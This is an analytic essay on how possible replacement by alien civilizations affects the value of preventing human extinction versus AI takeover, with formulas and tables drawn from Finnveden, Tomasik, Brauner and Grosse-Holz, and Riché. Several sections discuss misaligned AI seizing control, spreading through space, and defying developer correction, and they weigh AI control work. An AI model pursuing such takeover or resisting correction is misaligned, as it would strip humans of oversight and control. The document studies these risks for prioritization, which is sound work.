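# Alien replacement and the value of preventing human extinction and AI takeover

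## The argument that other civilizations would take our place

According to the replacement argument, if humanity died out, other civilizations might settle the planets and galaxies that human descendants might have settled. These civilizations could come from distant planets or from a later species on Earth. Most people who write about the very long-run effects of human extinction assume instead that this space would stay empty forever. If others would settle it, the value of human survival is the difference in value between what human descendants would do there and what the others would do. People who accept the argument have drawn opposite conclusions from it, largely because they disagree about what the other civilizations would be like.

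### Why so much rides on space

The argument matters most to longtermists, who hold that people today should be particularly concerned with how the far future goes. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend a stronger thesis, that impact on the far future is the most important feature of present actions. Much of their case rests on how many people could live in the future. A humanity confined to Earth for a million years, at ten billion lives a century, would add about 10^14 lives. A civilization spread across the Milky Way might add 10^36, or 10^45 if conscious digital minds are possible. These figures are very rough, but they differ so much that doubts about feasibility do little to narrow the gaps. The expected number of future lives is found by multiplying the size of each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. Even a 0.01% chance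 that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to that total, a billion billion times the Earthbound figure. Nearly all the expected lives are therefore in futures with space settlement.

The usual way to get from numbers of lives to value is the total view, which holds that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. An additional life therefore makes the outcome better if it is happy and worse if it is miserable, whenever and wherever it occurs. Brauner and Grosse-Holz work mostly from this view in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, and they say that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of the future comes from space settlement. If settlers lived badly on average, or spread suffering among animals and digital minds, the size of the future would count against survival. A future optimist judges the expected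 value of human space settlement to be positive, and a future pessimist judges it to be negative.

Greaves and MacAskill assume that future people will on average have lives of significantly positive welfare. They also call human extinction a persistent state, meaning that a world that enters it will stay in it for an extremely long time. Under these assumptions, reducing extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives, even on the Earthbound estimate of 10^14 lives.

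That sum is right only if a world without humans is worth nothing, and the total view gives no reason to think so. If lives count equally in any century, there is no obvious reason to ignore alien lives. Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, applies this to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was much greater than the difference between the first two, because only extinction destroys the whole future. Tabarrok replies that the difference between the last two is not large if aliens would supply the future's value anyway.

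AI takeover is the loss of human control to an AI whose goals are not the ones people wanted it to have. Longtermists usually class it with extinction as an existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole long-term potential, but it need not leave space empty. In the standard scenario, as Greaves and MacAskill describe it, the AI settles the stars, since more resources help with almost any goal, and it may create a vast workforce of other AIs whose welfare could matter morally. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that an AI revolution could kill every human without ending human-originating civilization. An AI that spreads may also keep other civilizations out of the space that extinction would have left open to them.

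### The value of surviving, less the value of being replaced

Lukas Finnveden expressed the argument as a short formula in 2019. Let s be the amount of space that settlers from Earth would gain, and p the chance that Earth-originating life survives long enough to gain it. Let v be the value of a unit of space settled from Earth, and a the value of a unit settled by aliens. Let q, the replacement share, be the expected fraction of s that aliens would settle if nobody came from Earth.

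With probability p, the space ends up worth sv. With probability 1 − p, others take a fraction q of it, which is worth qsa, and the rest stays empty and counts as zero. The expected value of the space is therefore

psv + (1 − p)qsa = qsa + sp(v − qa).

The first term on the right, qsa, is the value aliens would create in the space if Earth had no effect on it. Nothing anyone on Earth does changes this term, so we can drop it, which leaves sp(v − qa), Finnveden's expression for the value of the future.

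Finnveden's v averages over every kind of settler that might leave Earth, including a misaligned AI, which is why Finnveden counts AI alignment research as a way of raising v. In the cases below, v instead means the value of a unit of space settled by a human-descended civilization, and m means the value of a unit settled by a misaligned AI.

Longtermists can raise p in the formula, for instance by making nuclear war or an engineered pandemic less likely, or they can raise v, for instance by spreading better values. Each unit of p gained is worth s(v − qa), because survival takes from aliens some space they would have used. Each unit of v gained is worth sp, which doesn't include q. Better values in a surviving civilization displace no additional aliens, so their worth doesn't depend on what the aliens would have done.

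A made-up case shows how this can change priorities. In it, s and v are 1, p is 0.8, and the same budget could raise either p or v by 0.01. If space would otherwise stay empty, the extra survival is worth 0.01 and the extra quality 0.008, so survival is the better use of the budget. If aliens are instead exactly as good as humans and q is 0.64, the average from Finnveden's simulations of expanding civilizations, the extra survival is worth only 0.0036. The extra quality is still worth 0.008, more than twice as much.

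The size of the correction depends heavily on a. With q held at 0.64 and v positive, the cases run as follows:

| Value of alien settlement | Value of survival per unit of space, v − qa | Share of the naive value |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 (worthless) | v | 100% |
| a = v/2 (half as good as human settlement) | 0.68v | 68% |
| a = v (equally good) | 0.36v | 36% |
| a = −v (as bad as human settlement is good) | 1.64v | 164% |

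People tend to overlook the last row. If human settlement would be good and alien settlement harmful, replacement is a further reason for humanity to survive, because survival would keep harmful settlers out of 64% of the space as well as put good ones into all of it. But if human settlement would be good and alien settlement more than 1/q times as good, about 1.56 times here, humanity would do better to leave the space to aliens.

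The sign can also flip for a future pessimist. If v is −1, survival is a loss of 1 per unit of space on the naive accounting. But if alien settlement is twice as bad, at −2, then v − qa is −1 + 1.28, or +0.28, and the pessimist should want humanity to survive. The sign flips only if aliens are more than 1/q times as bad as humans. Finnveden gives this threshold as 1.4, which fits a q of about 0.7; at a q of 0.64 it is about 1.6. Below the threshold, the pessimist still prefers extinction, but less strongly. With a at −1.2, for example, survival is a loss of about 0.23 per unit instead of 1. A pessimist who expects aliens to do good has more reason to regret human expansion than the naive accounting implies.

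None of these corrections is large by longtermist standards. Keeping 36% of 10^36 lives leaves more than 10^35, and a factor of three will not change any comparison with the present generation. Tabarrok's conclusion that total extinction is hardly worse than near-extinction holds only if qa is so close to v that subtracting it leaves almost nothing. Finnveden doubts that displacing aliens would change anyone's mind about whether to focus on the long term, and expects it to play a small part in how longtermists divide their effort.

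A higher q would make that part larger. Maxime Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, quotes a 2023 exchange in which MacAskill suggested that one could reasonably put the chance of aliens settling "our" solar systems at 90% and consider their civilizations about as valuable as a human one. If q is 0.9 and a equals v, survival has a tenth of its naive value. MacAskill described preventing extinction in that case as changing how interstellar resources get used, since somebody will use them either way. The philosopher Toby Ord answered that humanity is more likely to be alone in the part of the universe it can affect, which would put q close to zero and leave survival with nearly all of its naive value.

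### When settlers meet

The formula assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives some reason to believe this. It argues that star systems held by technologically mature groups are plausibly easier to defend than to conquer, because attackers would face enormous distances and struggle to hit targets light-years away, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers came for. The paper discusses rival groups from Earth, but the same reasoning applies to aliens.

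Finnveden treats the matter as open. Phil Torres expects most civilizations to attack their neighbours for fear that the neighbours will attack first. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has worked on the physics of intergalactic settlement, suggests that a perfect scorched-earth strategy might become possible, which would take away any motive for conquest. If wars do happen they could waste resources or cause suffering on a huge scale, and human survival would create new frontiers along which to fight them. In Finnveden's simulations, the space that both Earth's settlers and others eventually reach, and that only one civilization would have reached had Earth never existed, amounts to about 36% of the space Earth's settlers get to first. (That this matches the 36% in the table is a coincidence.)

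If conflict reduces value by c for each unit of newly contested space, survival is worth roughly v − qa − 0.36c per unit gained. If aliens are as good as humans and war destroys exactly the value a unit would have had, a and c both equal v, and survival is worth nothing. Nobody knows whether c is close to that high, and it could be negative if contact is peaceful and profitable. But uncertainty about war can matter as much as uncertainty about q.

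Trade also complicates the formula. Swapping resources would probably add little to a future already so large. Finnveden considers a more interesting case, in which the neighbours are doing something terrible, such as experimenting on minds with no regard for their suffering, and a human-descended civilization offers them resources to use some equivalent of anaesthesia. The value of alien settlement, a, then depends partly on whether humans are around to bargain. The bargaining could also extend to space that Earth's settlers never hold, which the formula leaves out. Finnveden estimates that others will already occupy about 95% of the space that probes leaving Earth could ever reach by the time those probes arrive. A deal that improved the use of all that space by a twentieth of v per unit would be worth about as much, ignoring what humanity gave up in exchange, as everything humanity did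 with its own 5%.

The economist Robin Hanson gives this kind of influence the same prominence as settlement. He expects "grabby" aliens to control the whole universe within about a billion years. These are civilizations that expand fast, visibly change the space they hold and keep others from arising there. Hanson's *What Is At Stake?* lists two things humanity can still affect: the lives of its descendants until they meet aliens, and whatever effect those descendants have afterwards on the mix of alien cultures. The second depends on humanity having something worth copying, and on persuading or forcing others to copy it. Ord also remarked to MacAskill that interacting civilizations could behave in many different ways and that it is not clear which model is best, which is a fair caution about all such scenarios.

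The formula also assumes that value is linear in space, so that a civilization with twice the galaxies is worth twice as much. Someone who cares more about going from no galaxies to a thousand than about going from one thousand to three thousand cannot use the formula as it stands. The difference is largest for views on which total value has an upper limit, which *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses at length. On these views, if flourishing aliens elsewhere have already brought the universe close to the limit, human survival adds almost nothing to the total, even in regions the aliens would never have reached.

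The other assumption is that settlement between galaxies is possible. If ships can travel between stars but not between galaxies, only a civilization inside the Milky Way could take humanity's place there, and q might be very different from 0.64. Finnveden names this as one of the main uncertainties, but treats it largely as a practical question for anyone who holds the total view, because if travel between galaxies is possible, far more of the universe is open to influence, and present choices have the most effect in those scenarios.

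Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that possible replacement by other civilizations makes human survival more valuable on balance, especially for people who are pessimistic about the future. Riché argues that if other civilizations would claim most of the space anyway and use it about as well as humanity would, longtermists should give preventing extinction much lower priority. Hanson thinks replacement lowers the stakes but leaves them enormous, because "an astronomical amount" of the future's value still depends on what people do now.

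## The view that alien settlement could be worse than ours

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011, last updated 2019) takes seriously but does not quite accept the idea that someone pessimistic about the future should want humanity to survive because aliens would do more harm with the same space. Tomasik counts only suffering, not happiness, and thinks there is about a 70% chance that human settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents.

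Settlers might carry wild animals to new planets, where most would die in pain soon after birth. They might run simulations full of minds that can suffer, or build computing systems with components so similar to a brain's pain circuits that the components suffer too. They might also rescue suffering creatures they found elsewhere, but Tomasik doubts that this would make up for the suffering they caused. Life on planets uses a tiny fraction of the energy its stars give off, and settlers who captured the rest could run vastly more minds than they had rescued.

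Aliens could do all of this too. Tomasik gives two reasons to think that humans are kinder than the average civilization. Humans seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, probably in part because of parental impulses and trade. People also tend to agree more with their own society's morals than with those of a random other society, because their upbringing and human biology incline them that way.

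Neither reason is strong. The first compares humans with other animals, when the relevant comparison is with other spacefaring species. Tomasik concedes that any technologically advanced civilization might need some of the same traits. Aliens could use the second reason to conclude that they are the kinder ones. It may be a good reason for humans to prefer human settlers, but it isn't evidence that humans would treat the powerless better than aliens would.

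Human settlement could also be worse because descendants of humans would tend to simulate minds like their own. Such minds are more likely than whatever aliens run on their computers to be conscious, and to suffer in ways people would recognize. A callous alien civilization could therefore cause less suffering than a fairly kind human one, because fewer of its machines could feel anything.

### Tomasik's thresholds

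Suppose humans would do less harm than aliens. Tomasik gives settlement by a civilization with human values a score of −0.5 and settlement by random aliens a score of −1. Let P be the chance that aliens would come later if nobody from Earth settled the region. Leaving the space to them has an expected score of −P, so human settlement is the lesser harm if P is above 0.5. This is the comparison of v with qa, with P in place of q, but P equals q only if late arrivals get all the space. If aliens came so late that they could reach only half of it, a P of 0.8 would give a q of 0.4, and leaving the space to them would be the lesser harm.

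But settlers from Earth might not have human values. Competition could favour successors who had lost their ancestors' compassion, or a rogue AI could replace humans and pursue arbitrary goals. Tomasik calls the probability of this Q (unrelated to q) and at first scores the result at −1, the same as aliens. Settlement from Earth then scores −Q − 0.5(1 − Q). If Q is 0.5, the score is −0.75, so P has to be above 0.75. Tomasik suspects that 0.5 is too low, given how often dominant powers on Earth have fallen. If Q is 0.8, P has to be above 0.9.

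Aliens can lose control of their AI too. In the last version of the model, settlement by a rogue AI scores H, whoever built it, and aliens are as likely as humans to build one. Settlement from Earth scores HQ − 0.5(1 − Q), and alien settlement, if it happens, scores HQ − (1 − Q). If Q is 0.5, P must be above (H − 0.5)/(H − 1).

| Score for rogue AI, H | Settlement from Earth | Alien settlement, if it happens | P must be above |
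|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (causes no suffering) | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 (as bad as aliens in control of their AI) | −0.75 | −1 | 0.75 |
| −3 (three times as bad) | −1.75 | −2 | 0.875 |

Settlement from Earth is better by 0.25 in every row. But as rogue AI gets worse, both kinds of settlement get worse, and the 0.25 difference becomes a smaller part of the total. If the AI is harmful enough, the threshold approaches 100%.

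Tomasik doesn't commit to a value for H. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal, would still want to do science. It might experiment on sentient creatures, and its robot workers might suffer too. Tomasik expects some AIs of this kind to cause much more suffering than an AI with humane goals, and others to cause less.

The result depends on the assumption that humans and aliens are equally likely to lose control. If H is again −3, but aliens lose control 30% of the time and humans 50%, alien settlement scores −1.6. This is better than the −1.75 for settlement from Earth, so no value of P could justify settling. In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz raise the similar worry that humans may be worse at coordinating than, say, intelligent ants, and so more likely to build an uncontrolled AI that does worse than the ants would have done. They set the worry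 aside because it requires highly specific judgements. That is reasonable, but assuming equal odds is also a specific judgement.

Tomasik finds it hard to put P above 75%. One possible explanation for why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilizations is a Great Filter, a step between lifeless matter and space settlement that hardly anything gets past. Tomasik also mentions an argument that P is quite high, and gives these calculations as a main reason for remaining unsure whether settlement from Earth would be good or bad.

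Human decisions may also be logically correlated with alien ones, since beings who reason alike about the same problem tend to reach the same answer. If humans decided against settling space, aliens would then be slightly more likely to do the same. This makes abstaining look better than the thresholds imply, because P would be a little lower if humans abstained, and civilizations far beyond Earth's reach might hold back as well. Tomasik thinks the point is probably weak because he assumes that correlations between civilizations on different planets are small.

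Tomasik advises people who want to reduce suffering to bargain with supporters of space settlement, accepting their expansion in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. In a 2015 note in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, Tomasik withdraws support for work on existential risks other than AI. AI is an exception because most AIs capable of killing everyone would go on to settle space and spread suffering there, much as most human-controlled civilizations would.

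### Why pessimists and optimists respond differently

Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a more general reason to prefer human settlers. They judge futures by a person's reflected preferences, the moral preferences that person would have after ideal reflection. They assume these depend partly on being human, for instance on human culture or brain structure. If so, human descendants are more likely than aliens to want what people today would want on reflection, and would have the technology to bring it about.

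On this view, pessimists about human settlement should expect alien settlement to be even worse, so extinction no longer looks to them like a way to keep space free of harm. Optimists about human settlement could expect alien settlement to be either bad or just less good than ours, so their reason to prevent extinction may become stronger or weaker.

A footnote turns this into algebra. Let V and D be the amounts of value and disvalue that human settlement would create, so that its net value is V − D. The total for alien settlement, value and disvalue added together, is k(V + D). Brauner and Grosse-Holz put k between 0 and 1, because aliens with unfamiliar goals would probably produce less of anything that matters to humans, good or bad. The ratio of value to disvalue under alien settlement is r times the human ratio, and r is also between 0 and 1, because aliens would on average care less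 about creating value and reducing disvalue. With R standing for V/D, the expected value of human extinction is

qk(V + D) × (rR − 1)/(rR + 1).

(Brauner and Grosse-Holz write a probability of replacement where q stands here, but they allow for scaling it down because later settlers would probably claim less space, which makes it the replacement share.)

The expected value of extinction is negative if rR is below 1 and positive if rR is above 1. A pessimist thinks R is below 1, so rR is also below 1, which always counts in favour of preventing extinction. An optimist thinks R is above 1, so rR could be above or below 1.

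A pessimist might expect 2 units of value and 3 of disvalue from human settlement, a net loss of 1. If r is 0.5 and k is 1, aliens would create 1.25 units of value and 3.75 of disvalue, a net loss of 2.5. If q is 0.64, the expected loss after extinction is 1.6. That is more than the loss of 1 from human settlement, so this pessimist should want humanity to survive. If q were below 0.4, extinction would still be the better outcome.

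Suppose an optimist expects 3 units of value and 2 of disvalue, a net gain of 1. With the same r, k and q, aliens would do net harm of about 0.71, which would raise the value of survival from 1 to about 1.46. If r is 0.8 instead, aliens would do net good of about 0.45, which would lower the value of survival from 1 to about 0.71.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude from rough guesses at the parameters that pessimists should move considerably towards preventing extinction, and optimists moderately away from it. If so, someone split evenly between the two positions should value survival more than before.

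The pessimist in the example is mild, however, and the argument is weaker for stronger pessimists. Someone who expects 1 unit of value and 4 of disvalue from human settlement would need a q above 0.77 before wanting humanity to survive. For someone who counts only suffering, as Tomasik's model does, V is 0 and alien settlement is exactly k times as bad as human settlement. Since k cannot be above 1, alien settlement is never worse than human settlement, and the verdict cannot change sign. Tomasik's scores of −0.5 and −1 would require a k of 2. The argument therefore fails for the pessimists who object most strongly to human settlement, unless they have a separate reason to think that aliens would cause more suffering in total.

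A small k weakens the argument for mild pessimists too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that alien goals might be so different from human ones that alien settlement would often look close to neutral. If k is 0.1, the first pessimist's loss from survival shrinks only from 1 to 0.84.

### Do pessimists and optimists rank futures alike?

The derivation assumes that pessimists and optimists would rank possible futures in the same order, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that this may not be so. The assumption is reasonable if the two camps disagree only about facts, such as how future people will treat digital minds, but it can fail if they disagree about values. For example, one possible galaxy is full of alien machines that feel nothing, and another is full of human descendants, most of them very happy and a few in agony. An optimist who thinks the happiness outweighs the agony will prefer the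 human galaxy, but a pessimist who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for agony will prefer the machines. The prospect of replacement by such aliens therefore gives that pessimist no reason to prevent extinction.

The claim about reflected preferences is doubtful for some of the same people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that people whose considered values are opposed to most of humanity's should expect future humans sometimes to do the opposite of what those people would want. Several readers of a draft of their article also said they imagined their own reflected preferences to be independent of anything specifically human.

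A comment on *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* goes further, arguing that someone who values a thing only because humans value it should, to be impartial, also value what aliens value. Closeness to human preferences would then be no advantage. People who care about welfare wherever it occurs avoid this objection, since they can still condemn aliens who torture their digital servants. But they need evidence that humans would treat such minds better than aliens would, and a shared culture or brain structure isn't such evidence.

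### What anyone can know about alien values

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a 2021 critique by Anthony DiGiovanni, who doubts that such evidence can be robust. Humans are the only known example of a species that might settle space, and their record is mixed. They have extended moral concern beyond their own tribes to other people, and partly to animals. They have also committed genocide, expanded factory farming exponentially, and shown a degree of proactive aggression (planned rather than provoked violence) unique among primates.

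DiGiovanni expects evolution to make other biological species care about spreading sentient life about as much as humans do. Whether they would care as much about reducing suffering depends on where impartial altruism comes from. If it comes from natural selection for cooperation and from rational reflection, aliens would plausibly have it too. If it depends on particular cultures, as work by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggests, human altruism could be more unusual. Even then, common economic pressures might produce similar cultures on many planets.

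Reflection might also lead every advanced civilization to the same moral truths, if there are any. Tomasik is sceptical, and points out that many brilliant people know how much animals suffer for meat and eat it anyway. A superintelligent alien could likewise fully understand suffering and have no motive to prevent it.

DiGiovanni argues that alien goals might not leave space nearly neutral in value. Aliens who cared about entirely different things would create less of what humans value, and perhaps less suffering too. But the reduction in suffering may be small, because suffering is simpler to produce than a good life, which may need many things to go right at once. It is already bad if a machine happens to feel pain. In the derivation's terms, strange goals could lower r a lot without lowering k much.

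The same uncertainty applies to a species that might evolve on Earth after humans. The essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilization than humans have, and chimpanzees or killer whales a much less compassionate one. Tomasik leans towards expecting less compassion, because humans value compassion a lot and a random species would probably value something else more. Simon Knutsson objected that any species able to settle space would first have to stop fighting itself, which might make it more peaceful than humans are now. Tomasik answered that authoritarian rule, or strong loyalty within a group, could keep the peace without kindness to outsiders.

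Tomasik put the chance that another species from Earth would settle space at about 10%. At those odds, the replacements would have to do more than ten times as much harm as humans to give a pessimist a reason to want humanity to survive.

Competition for space could also make settlers from different planets more alike than their ancestors were. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that the civilizations that expand most will tend to hold values that favour expansion. Concern about causing suffering might make a civilization pause before each new settlement, which would slow it relative to one that cared only about multiplying life. This is a reason to expect the aliens who hold most space to have little compassion. But the same selection would act on humanity's successors in any future where they became numerous, so it lowers v as well as a, and the gap between the two could close.

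Not everyone expects aliens to do net harm. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* gives odds, which it describes as very rough and off-the-cuff, on how well various settlers would do. For aliens with the help of superintelligent AI, these odds imply about a 46% chance of a future that is at least "pretty good", a 5% chance of a dystopia, and a mediocre future otherwise. For humans with such help, they make the best outcome on the scale almost certain. On these numbers, a is probably positive but well below v.

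Because the comparison is so uncertain, DiGiovanni does not rely on it. He says it is arguably better to work on how good future lives will be, if they exist, than to try to raise or lower the chance of extinction.

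## The view that extinction matters less and AI takeover more

Someone who expects aliens to use space well has more reason to fear a rogue AI than a pandemic that kills everyone. *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example in which one advanced civilization arises for every hundred galaxies, and each can reach its own hundred and its neighbours'. If a pandemic kills everyone on Earth, a neighbouring civilization may settle Earth's hundred galaxies and do something worthwhile there. If a rogue AI kills everyone and spreads, it will probably keep the galaxies for itself and fill them with paperclips or something equally pointless. The questioner concludes that preventing rogue AI deserves more effort relative to other risks. The questioner also offers a weak reason to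 expect decent aliens, which is that humans value fun and learning because both helped their ancestors, and aliens may have evolved under similar pressures.

### Comparing extinction with takeover

As before, preventing extinction gains v − qa per unit of space. Preventing an AI takeover gains v − m, because the AI would have held all the space and left none for aliens. The second gain minus the first is qa − m, so takeover is worse than extinction whenever m is below qa.

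One commenter on the forum question put numbers on this, using a q of 0.7 from Finnveden's work. If aliens are as good as humans and the AI's settlement is worth nothing, preventing takeover is about three times as good as preventing extinction. The exact ratio is 1/0.3, or 3.3, and it falls to 2.8 if q is 0.64. Other values of a and m change it a good deal (v is positive throughout):

| Alien settlement | AI settlement | Takeover prevention ÷ extinction prevention, q = 0.70 | Same ratio, q = 0.64 |
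|---|---|---|---|
| a = v | m = 0 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| a = v | m = −v/2 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| a = v | m = v/2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| a = v/2 | m = 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a = 0 | m = 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| a = −v | m = 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the last row, aliens would do as much harm as humans would do good. A worthless AI is then better than extinction, because it keeps the aliens out.

People disagree widely about m. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the same forum, MacAskill put the chance that a takeover would lead to many conscious AIs at 80% or more. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, expected a single AI with no consciousness and no interest in anything humans value, which would make m zero. MacAskill's answer could raise or lower m, since conscious AIs might live well or badly.

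An AI that takes over might also fail to spread. Riché suggests that an early AI might not survive the destruction of humanity, or might not care about space. Another commenter on the forum question thought many AI catastrophes would leave room for aliens, and would not put more than 90% on any particular feature of the world after such a catastrophe. If the AI has only a 50% chance of spreading, the 3.3 in the first row falls to about 2.2.

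MacAskill thinks such cases are very rare. He told Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, that AI would still settle other star systems in essentially all the worlds where it disempowers humanity. On this view, AI safety is almost entirely about who guides the future rather than whether there is one. He also thought technological life would probably evolve again on Earth after a biological catastrophe, and he put the chance below 1% that any event before 2100 would permanently prevent Earth-originating life from settling other star systems.

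The philosopher Andreas Mogensen had been more doubtful in Tremlett's symposium, where he found it reasonably plausible that evolution rarely produces a culture that accumulates technology as human culture does. If so, a pandemic that killed all humans would probably end the chance of settlement from Earth, and q would depend almost entirely on aliens.

In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson treats a universe full of advanced creatures as nearly certain. He thinks what counts in the long run is the difference humanity makes to a mix of hundreds or more civilizations. He therefore wants people to work about as hard at becoming worth copying as at staying alive. By this standard, extinction removes humanity's contribution to the mix, while takeover replaces it with an AI's. A human civilization that survived but set its neighbours a bad example would also count as a failure, even if life within it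 was good.

### Riché's hypotheses and priorities

Riché's 2025 series of posts develops the argument furthest. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* sets out three hypotheses:

- The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis: when making decisions, we should assume that other civilizations will claim most of the resources a human-descended civilization would have claimed.
- The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis: a human-descended civilization would create about as much expected value from each unit of resources as the others would.
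- The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, which combines them: changing the chance that humanity settles space matters little compared with improving the settlement if it happens.

Riché estimates q at 84%, which depends on treating our decisions as evidence of what exact copies of us decide elsewhere. For similarity, Riché guesses that other civilizations would create 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources, but uses 90% to be cautious. Multiplying 0.84 by 0.9 gives about 75%, so survival is worth about a quarter of its naive value.

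The similarity figure is very uncertain. Riché's own 80% range for it is 0.25 to 2. With q at 84%, aliens would recover from 21% to 168% of the value humans would have created, and at the top of that range human extinction would be better than survival.

Riché also considers the possibility that a humanity saved from a pandemic later loses control of its AI. In the more optimistic of two scenarios, humans have a 50% chance of aligning their AI, meaning that it pursues good goals. An aligned AI always settles space, and a misaligned one does so half the time, so two thirds of settlement from Earth is aligned. If aligned settlement is worth 1 and misaligned settlement 0, the average is 0.67. Aliens face the same danger from their own AI, so their settlement is no better on average, and what they recover after human extinction is worth 75% of 0.67, or 0.5.

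| Change in outcome | Gain if space would otherwise stay empty | Gain if aliens recover 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's settlers spread, where nobody from Earth would have | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Aligned settlers spread instead of a misaligned AI | 1 | 1 |
| A misaligned AI stays at home instead of spreading | 0 | 0.5 |

Replacing a misaligned AI with aligned settlers is now worth six times as much as preventing extinction. The ratio is larger than 3.3 mainly because survival no longer guarantees a good outcome.

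The table treats every percentage point of probability as equally easy to gain. Riché prefers to assume that a given effort moves a probability most when it is near 50% and least when it is near 0% or 100%. Under that assumption, Riché's formulas give equal effort on alignment, on keeping a misaligned AI at home and on preventing extinction relative values of 8, 3 and 1, respectively. If space would otherwise stay empty, the values are 8, 0 and 4. The proportions are the same in the pessimistic scenario, where the chance of alignment is 1%.

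Longtermists who accepted this ranking would do much less about nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They would also reconsider some work on AI, and Riché's main example is AI control, which tries to contain systems that may already be misaligned. An early AI that killed everyone might be too weak to survive afterwards, which could leave space open to aliens. If that AI were contained, humanity might survive only until a stronger AI took over and spread through space. Riché says such changes in priority are speculative.

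Keeping a misaligned AI out of space is part of what Riché calls "Plan B" AI safety, meaning work on how the future goes if alignment fails. Developers might train early systems to have an active desire not to colonize space, and remove that desire later if the systems still accept correction. But the desire would have to survive whatever went wrong with the rest of the training. An AI that has defied its developers about everything else may defy them about this too, so 3 could easily be too high.

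### Would other civilizations be like ours?

Riché's *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025) argues for similarity, starting from the mediocrity principle: without information that sets humanity apart, we should expect its settlement to be about as valuable as any other civilization's. We can barely predict what our own civilization will do in the far future, so humanity would have to be very unusual before we could expect its settlement to be much better or worse than average.

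The post then argues that the people who shape space settlement are probably alike across civilizations. On Earth these might be the ten most influential people in AI if power is concentrated, or the top ten thousand if it isn't. They emerge from a long series of contests. Life based on carbon and water probably produces spacefaring species faster than other chemistries do, and so takes most of the space. On each planet one species comes to dominate, and then the fastest-growing regions, countries and companies gain control of the technology. Evolution elsewhere would plausibly tie pleasure to food and reproduction, and suffering to injury. Any large society also has to stop people from enjoying public goods without contributing to them, which favours norms of fairness and cooperation. Civilizations that cooperate badly may destroy themselves before they reach space.

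These pressures give some reason to expect settlers who are clever, ambitious and good at working together. They are much weaker evidence of how settlers would treat animals or digital minds that have nothing to offer in return, and the value of settlement may depend mostly on that treatment. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* presents only the case for similarity, though Riché says elsewhere in the series that the hypothesis could fail for people who care only about their own precise values and expect to pass them on to AI.

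Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, told Riché in Tremlett's symposium that similarity seemed implausible. John argued that people can steer the human future towards the outcomes they judge best but cannot steer the aliens' future, and that the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché answered that the hypothesis concerns how much value each civilization would create on average, whoever can influence it. That is a fair answer, and John's point supports Riché's priorities, since it is a reason to work on improving the human future. But people who expect their steering to succeed should also expect v to exceed a.

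MacAskill made a similar objection more precisely. Suppose Earth-originating civilization is worth V, and everyone working together could raise that to V+ or lower it to V−. It seems arbitrary to assume that aliens will achieve V rather than V+ or V−. MacAskill would instead ask whether humanity's prospects are better or worse than those of a random civilization. Riché replied that the choice among these values hardly matters if they differ by less than 1%, and that the difference might become large only for people with unusual influence, such as those who choose the moral values of the first superintelligent AI.

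This reply is hard to reconcile with ranking alignment first. Alignment work has much to gain only if people working together could greatly change the value of the future, and in that case humanity could easily be very different from a random civilization. MacAskill and Riché did agree that replacement would cut the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most.

John also asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much the same as letting aliens take over. Riché said it would not, because aliens still have a chance of aligning their AI, while with a misaligned AI from Earth, alignment has already failed. Riché considers releasing such an AI strongly negative.

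An astrobiologist who commented on *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* raised the possibility that intelligent aliens are not conscious. Leaving space to them could then mean a universe without anyone to enjoy it, and the commenter would not take that chance before testing the aliens with a perfect theory of consciousness. Riché replied that if consciousness affects behaviour, evolution probably favoured it elsewhere too, and if it doesn't, we have no reason to think that alien descendants are less likely than ours to be conscious. This reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, because evolution may have produced the same behaviour elsewhere without consciousness.

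In a comment on Tabarrok's essay, Arepo replied to the argument that human descendants would come closer to our values than aliens would. Arepo argued that if value is arbitrary, rather than something any intelligent being could discover, human descendants would be very unlikely to keep anything like today's values over billions of years.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that humanity might be worth preserving even if it is only average. Different species may have different kinds of experience, and a galaxy with many civilizations could be more resilient and interesting than one with a single culture, though it might also have more wars. On this view, survival is worth more than v − qa, because the formula omits the value of variety.

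### Whether aliens make AI a better gamble

Tabarrok draws nearly the opposite lesson about AI. Longtermists often follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. The rule is attractive if a disaster would eliminate the universe's whole future. If aliens would supply that future anyway, Tabarrok argues, longtermists should take more risks to raise expected value. AI and biotechnology, which could lead to either utopia or extinction, then look much better. Climate change looks worse, because its low chance of causing extinction is less of an advantage.

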